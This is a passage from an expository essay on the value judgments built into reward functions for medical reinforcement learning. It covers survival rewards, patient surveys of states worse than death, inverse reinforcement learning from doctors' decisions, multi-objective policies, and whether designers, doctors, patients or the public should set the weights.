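3. The rate of exchange must therefore come from somebody's valuation, even if that person copied the constants from an earlier article or never noticed that γ changes the trade-off rate.

The first step of the argument doesn't apply when one treatment is better in every respect, because any sensible discount rate then gives the same answer. The conclusion also doesn't make all rewards equally defensible. The NEWS2 reward, for example, ranked an early death above survival after three days of abnormal vital signs, and nobody values those outcomes that way.

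### Is survival a neutral goal?

A reward for survival alone is open to the ethical objection that it gives every survivor the same value, whatever condition they are in. This reward seems to avoid the question of who should decide what counts, because nearly everyone wants to survive and a hospital can record survival without judging it. *medR* objects to it for a different reason, which is that survival is a noisy signal of good treatment.

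Patients do not see it that way, as Emily Rubin and colleagues found in *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016). According to CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, they asked 180 patients at a Philadelphia hospital to rate several conditions on a five-point scale, from worse than death to much better than death. The patients were at least 60 years old and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* gives these results:

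| Condition | Patients who rated it equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | 68.9% |
| Needing a breathing tube to live | 67.2% |
| Needing care around the clock | 53.9% |

By contrast, more than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

The survey was small and came from one hospital, and its percentages combine "equal to death" with "worse than death". Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) also reports Rubin and colleagues' warning that patients may underestimate how well they would adapt. A patient's rating of depending on a breathing tube is also weak evidence of how they would rate three days on a ventilator followed by recovery. But the survey shows that many patients would reject a scale that counts all survivors the same.

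Suppose treatment A has 80% survival, but 30% of the survivors need care around the clock. Treatment B has 70% survival, and only 5% of the survivors need such care. A survival reward chooses A. Now let death be worth 0, a good recovery 1, and survival with constant care $u$. Then

$$V_A = 0.56 + 0.24u, \qquad V_B = 0.665 + 0.035u$$

and A is better only if $u$ is above 0.51. A patient who considers constant care as bad as death should choose B, and one who considers it nearly as good as full recovery should choose A. The survival reward sets $u$ to 1 for both of them.

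### Why a majority rating is a poor replacement

Most patients in the survey rated incontinence no better than death, but 31% rated it better. If a designer gave both outcomes the same reward, the model would expose that 31% to a higher risk of dying to avoid a condition they would accept.

*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* adds that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean that doctors should let them die of it. It urges special caution with patients who have permanently lost their cognitive capacities and never said what they would want.

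Ratings also depend on the circumstances that people imagine. In *Does context matter?*, respondents in three countries chose between health states described by the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that covers five aspects of health at five levels each. Some received no further context, while others imagined being in palliative care with three months to live and limited support.

| Country | States valued as worse than dead, no context | States valued as worse than dead, palliative care |
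|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The context at least doubled the share in every country, so a reward based on the ordinary ratings could misrepresent patients near the end of life. A reward based on Australian answers also might not suit Ireland.

### Patients for whom survival was no longer the aim

The AI Clinician's team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximize survival and their decisions would have distorted the policy. This is reasonable for training, but it means the team applied the survival reward only to patients whose doctors were still aiming for survival.

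The records did not directly identify these patients, so the team excluded anyone who had received a vasopressor, was no longer receiving one when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule can miss patients whose doctors withdrew a ventilator but had never given a vasopressor. It can also exclude patients who seemed to have recovered from shock and then died unexpectedly.

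Suppose doctors stop the vasopressor in 100 patients at the end of their records. Ten die within a day because treatment has become futile, ten die within a day although doctors expected them to live, and 80 survive. Excluding only the futile cases would leave a survival rate of 80 out of 90, or 89%. The rule removes all 20 deaths, which raises the survival rate to 100% and makes stopping the drug look safer than it was.

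The goal of treatment can change during a patient's care. Doctors may discuss comfort care with the family while continuing full treatment for two days to see whether the patient improves. A model with a fixed survival reward would give the same advice even if the goal changed to comfort, so someone would have to update the reward or stop using the model.

### Can doctors' decisions reveal the values?

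The designer may not need to choose any values, because doctors have already applied theirs to thousands of patients. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best policy under a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover doctors' values by searching for a reward that would explain their recorded decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this inverse problem to a 2000 article by Ng and Russell, who thought that a reward often describes behavior more concisely than a policy does. In medicine, the hope is that a model could adopt doctors' goals without copying their mistakes.

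Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied the method to patients in the Boston database. Every ten minutes, the model decides whether a patient should be on a ventilator and chooses one of four levels of the sedative propofol. The team wrote a reward with seven parts and left their weights open. For any set of weights $R$, an algorithm estimates the value $Q^*$ of each action, and the method assumes that doctors choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

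$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

where a higher α means that doctors choose the best action more consistently. Multiplying these probabilities over all recorded decisions shows how well the weights explain the records. The program then moves to nearby weights, repeats the calculation, and favors those that make the doctors' decisions more probable.

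Yu and colleagues compared the inferred weights with a policy that weights all seven parts equally.

| Part of the reward | Equal weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in vital signs | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Staying off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off the ventilator when oxygen criteria are not met | 0.14 | 0.08 |
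| Staying on the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| **Agreement with doctors' actions** | **53.5%** | **53.9%** |

The inferred penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator is a seventh of the equal-weight penalty, yet the two policies match doctors almost equally often. Policies using three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of doctors' decisions, so the records are enough to rule out some weights, but not to determine which of the two sets in the table is closer to what doctors valued.

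The largest inferred weight is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues describe it as the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator and conclude that doctors give this penalty high priority. But the term has a plus sign in the printed formula, so it rewards staying on the ventilator. If they trained the model with that formula, the weight means the opposite of what they conclude.

The team also left out patients who died in hospital, so the weights cannot be used to estimate how much comfort or time on a ventilator doctors would trade for survival. The inferred policy matched sedation decisions more often for patients with worse outcomes, agreeing with 63.4% of decisions for those who needed a breathing tube more than once and 44.5% for those who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt.

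### Why more records would not settle it

Some of the ambiguity would remain with unlimited data. Potential-based shaping is useful to a designer because it leaves the best policy unchanged. For someone trying to infer the reward, the same property is an obstacle. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the same kind of choice rule as Yu and colleagues. For a given γ, two rewards $r$ and $r'$ then lead to the same behavior exactly when some function $\Phi$ of the patient's state satisfies

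$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

Two rewards may lead doctors to the same decisions even if one includes a large bonus for a better SOFA score and the other includes none.

The simplest reward that fits the doctors' choices is the logarithm of the probability of each choice. If doctors give a vasopressor to 30% of the patients in some state, giving it gets a reward of log 0.3 = −1.20, and withholding it gets log 0.7 = −0.36. With these rewards, the future value of every state is zero, so the choice rule reproduces the 30% at any γ. The reward fits the choices perfectly but doesn't explain why doctors made them. Because it fits at any γ, researchers cannot infer γ from the choices alone, so van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known.

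This ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies under the same conditions, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. It matters when a new drug changes what happens to patients, since the added terms may no longer cancel. It also matters to anyone who wants to infer the doctors' values from the reward.

### The inferred values depend on the assumed γ

Suppose a doctor is indifferent between relieving one unit of pain now and raising the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, when the outcome is 18 steps away. If $w$ is the value of survival in units of pain relief, then $1 = 0.02\,w\,\gamma^{18}$. The doctor's indifference implies that survival is worth 50 units at γ = 1, 60 at γ = 0.99 and 333 at γ = 0.9. A researcher who assumes a lower γ will conclude from the same judgment that the doctor values survival more.

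Van der Laan and colleagues show how large this effect can be in real choices, though the people choosing were patients. They used a 1987 survey to reconstruct 731 short illnesses among employed American men. On each day of illness, a man could work or stay at home, and see a doctor or not. They set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to 0 and estimated the other rewards relative to it. The table gives the results for the first day of illness.

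| Assumed γ per day | Work and see a doctor | Stay at home, no doctor | Stay at home and see a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.01 | −0.41 | −2.62 |
| 0.5 | −1.91 | −0.34 | −2.45 |
| 0.9 | −1.51 | 0.18 | −1.56 |
| 0.95 | −1.32 | 0.46 | −1.09 |
| 0.99 | −1.05 | 0.86 | −0.40 |

The men apparently disliked staying at home compared with working if they cared only about the present day (γ = 0, confidence interval −0.57 to −0.24), but liked it if they looked far ahead (γ = 0.99, confidence interval 0.35 to 1.37). Both intervals exclude zero. Every row is based on the same behavior, so the rows differ only in the assumption about how the men valued later days.

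Setting one reward to 0 is also an assumption, because it implies that a day at work is worth the same to a man with a mild cold as to one who can barely stand. Predictions about behavior were more stable than the rewards. The researchers estimated that if the men could not see a doctor during the first three days, the expected discounted number of visits would fall by 0.23, whether γ was 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

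Observing the same decision-makers under different conditions can narrow the possible explanations for their choices. If doctors with the same values worked in two hospitals, and a treatment took effect faster in one, the difference in their choices would help show how they weigh delay. But it is hard to find hospitals where treatment has different consequences but doctors have the same values.

Even a perfectly inferred reward would describe what doctors did, which is not always what they should have done. Yu and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which failed to settle on an answer. They attributed this partly to influences on the length of stay such as bed shortages and individual doctors' habits. With an inverse method, influences like these can be included in the reward as if they were doctors' values. If doctors moved patients out early because the unit was full, the inferred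 reward may favor short stays, and the model may then recommend early discharge even when beds are free.

### Keeping several goals apart

A designer can also avoid a single set of weights and report each goal separately. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Consider four invented policies:

| Policy | Survival | Average days on a ventilator |
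|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 12 |
| B | 80% | 8 |
| C | 79% | 9 |
| D | 74% | 6 |

B gives more survival and less ventilation than C, so C is a worse choice for anyone who wants both. Choosing among A, B and D depends on how much survival one would give up to avoid a day on the ventilator. A is best if the answer is less than 0.5 percentage points, B if it is between 0.5 and 3, and D if it is more than 3.

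*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) presents a way to learn the best treatment for every such rate at once. It applies the method to a trial of schizophrenia drugs, where one patient may care most about symptoms and another about weight gain. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2019) used Pareto optimality in a model for ordering blood tests in intensive care. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* discusses their model as an example of learning with several objectives.

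These methods let a patient or doctor help decide how much each goal matters, which is a real improvement over fixing this during training. But the designer still makes a value judgment in choosing which goals to include, and any goal left out counts for nothing. Adding goals also makes it harder to choose a policy, because fewer policies can be ruled out as worse than another on every goal. If 100 policies had random and independent scores, about 5 would be Pareto-optimal with two goals, 14 with three and 44 with five, which is too many for a doctor to usefully choose among at a bedside.

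Noise also makes the choice harder. With an effective sample size of 200, the 95% interval is ±4.7 percentage points, which is too wide for hospital records to reliably separate A from B or show that C is worse than B. The designer should also measure each goal at γ = 1, because a lower γ would give later results less weight before anyone sees the list.

### Should patients set γ?

*Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* describes a way to adjust a policy without retraining it, which could let patients set their own priorities. In a test on a simulated cancer patient, the reward balanced shrinking the tumor against preserving natural killer cells, a type of immune cell. Policies were trained at three weights for the immune cells (0, 5 and 10), and a second model learned to predict what a policy would do at the weights in between. At eight of those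 weights, the predicted policies earned an average reward of 102, compared with 41 for the best competing method. Training the second model took about 15 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for each new policy.

The experiment varied the weight of a side effect, which is something a patient can understand. Letting patients adjust γ is only a proposal, and its own example shows how it could go wrong. In that example, a patient with diabetes wants tighter control of blood sugar before an important event. If the event is two weeks away and the model makes one decision a day, lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the weight of that day to 23%, while tomorrow keeps 90%, so the event counts less even though the patient wanted it to count more. An extra reward for good control on the days that matter would express the request directly.

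In sepsis, the misunderstanding could be worse. Suppose a patient says that the next few days matter more than the distant future, and the doctor lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the model will now give up as much as a 27% chance of survival, up from 7%, to postpone a certain death by 60 hours. If the patient was asking for comfort, the change may prolong their dying instead.

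Doctors should therefore ask about outcomes, for example how much chance of survival a patient would give up to avoid needing care around the clock. The designer can translate the answer into a reward and leave γ at 1.

### Weights that trials already use

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they combine several outcomes into one endpoint. A trial that counts either death or dialysis as a failure gives the two the same weight.

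Ventilator-free days fix the weights less obviously. Under the 28-day rule, a patient still on the ventilator on day 28 scores 0, the same as one who has died. Many of the patients Rubin and colleagues surveyed might accept that for someone who will never breathe unaided, but it is plainly wrong for someone who comes off the ventilator on day 30 and goes home.

The rule also makes the value of saving a life depend on how quickly the patient recovers. Saving somebody who comes off the ventilator on day 8 adds 20 days, but saving somebody who comes off on day 25 adds only 3, the same as taking three other survivors off one day earlier. If a share $p$ of patients survives with an average of $v$ ventilator-free days each, taking all survivors off the ventilator one day earlier offsets a drop in survival of about $p/v$. With 80% survival, this is 4 percentage points when $v$ is 20 and 8 points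 when $v$ is 10, so survival counts least for the patients who recover most slowly.

A hierarchical composite is meant to put survival first. The second ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial used one to compare each patient in one group with each patient in the other. A survivor beats a patient who died, and if both survive, the one who needed less organ support wins. Lower-ranked outcomes only break ties within a pair, but they can still outweigh survival in the total across all pairs.

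Suppose 70% of patients survive on the first treatment and 75% on the second, and each patient in one group is paired with each patient in the other. When both patients in a pair survive, the one from the first group needs less organ support 60% of the time. The first group wins 17.5% of all pairs on survival and 31.5% on organ support, for a total of 49%. The second wins 22.5% and 21%, for a total of 43.5%. The first treatment therefore comes out ahead, even though it has five more deaths per hundred patients.

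Surveys that ask people how important each outcome is don't supply the missing weights either. In the *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* in COVID-19, health professionals gave death and respiratory failure the same importance, 9.0 on a scale from 1 to 9. Patients and their families gave death 7.5 and respiratory failure 6.6. These answers help researchers decide what to measure. But if a reward weighted outcomes by the professionals' scores, a model could accept one death to prevent one case of respiratory failure, which few of the professionals can have meant.

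### Designers, doctors, patients or the public?

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that fixed and hidden values in a treatment model could bring back paternalism, in which the doctor's side decides what is good for the patient. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She called for models that can adapt to each patient's values. In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that her argument confuses giving advice with making the decision, since a doctor and patient can still reject the top-ranked treatment.

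Clinicians need to see how a treatment ranking balances survival against patients' condition before they can make an informed objection to it, and a single discounted value does not show this. If a sepsis model instead reports 80% survival for one dose and 75% for another, along with the expected condition of the survivors, clinicians have specific grounds for disagreeing with its recommendation.

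Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) make a related point about diagnosis in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*. A program that labels scans as suspicious needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. If a patient considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy makes sense above a risk of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. For a patient who considers it four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. At a risk of 15%, the first patient should have the biopsy and the second should not. A doctor can adjust such a threshold during a conversation, but the values in a treatment policy are much harder to change after training because they affect every step of it.

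Designers have the weakest claim to choose these values, but currently they usually do so by default. They may also copy earlier values without discussion, as in a 2026 model that uses the SOFA and lactate constants from 2017. Designers can contribute by explaining what each constant implies, for example in percentage points of survival per SOFA point.

Doctors know more about what survivors go through and can spot a trade-off that no patient would accept, but they also have their own values. Fiester's *Surrogate Wars* describes a ranking that many clinicians bring to disputes with families, in which death can be better for a patient than life with severe suffering or cognitive loss. One of the most common causes of moral distress among clinicians is continuing aggressive treatment because the family insists on it. A reward based on the clinicians' ranking would build their answer to this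 dispute into the model before the family had a chance to speak.

Patients have the strongest claim, since the outcome is theirs. But many people with septic shock are too ill to answer, so relatives have to speak for them. Answers may also reflect circumstances that a hospital should not treat as values. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *“It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced”*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana about conditions they considered worse than death. One reason participants gave for preferring death was the financial burden on themselves and their families. A doctor should respect an informed refusal of treatment, whatever the reason for it. But if a designer built such answers into the reward for everyone, it would assign a lower value to poor patients' lives because of the cost of care.

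The public should have a say in the reward when patients compete for the same resources. One patient can decide how much an extra day in intensive care is worth to them, but not how much the bed is worth to the next patient. A hospital or health service can openly set the reward's penalty for occupying a bed and be held accountable for it. The public is less suited to judging what life with a disability is worth to a particular patient, because most people asked have never lived with that disability.

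When nobody knows what a patient would want, undiscounted survival is a reasonable default, though not a neutral one. Patients who survive can refuse further treatment later, a choice they would lose if they died because the reward undervalued survival. This reason is weaker for patients who are likely to survive without being able to express a wish. For them, the people who knew them should make the decision instead of leaving it to a constant in the reward.
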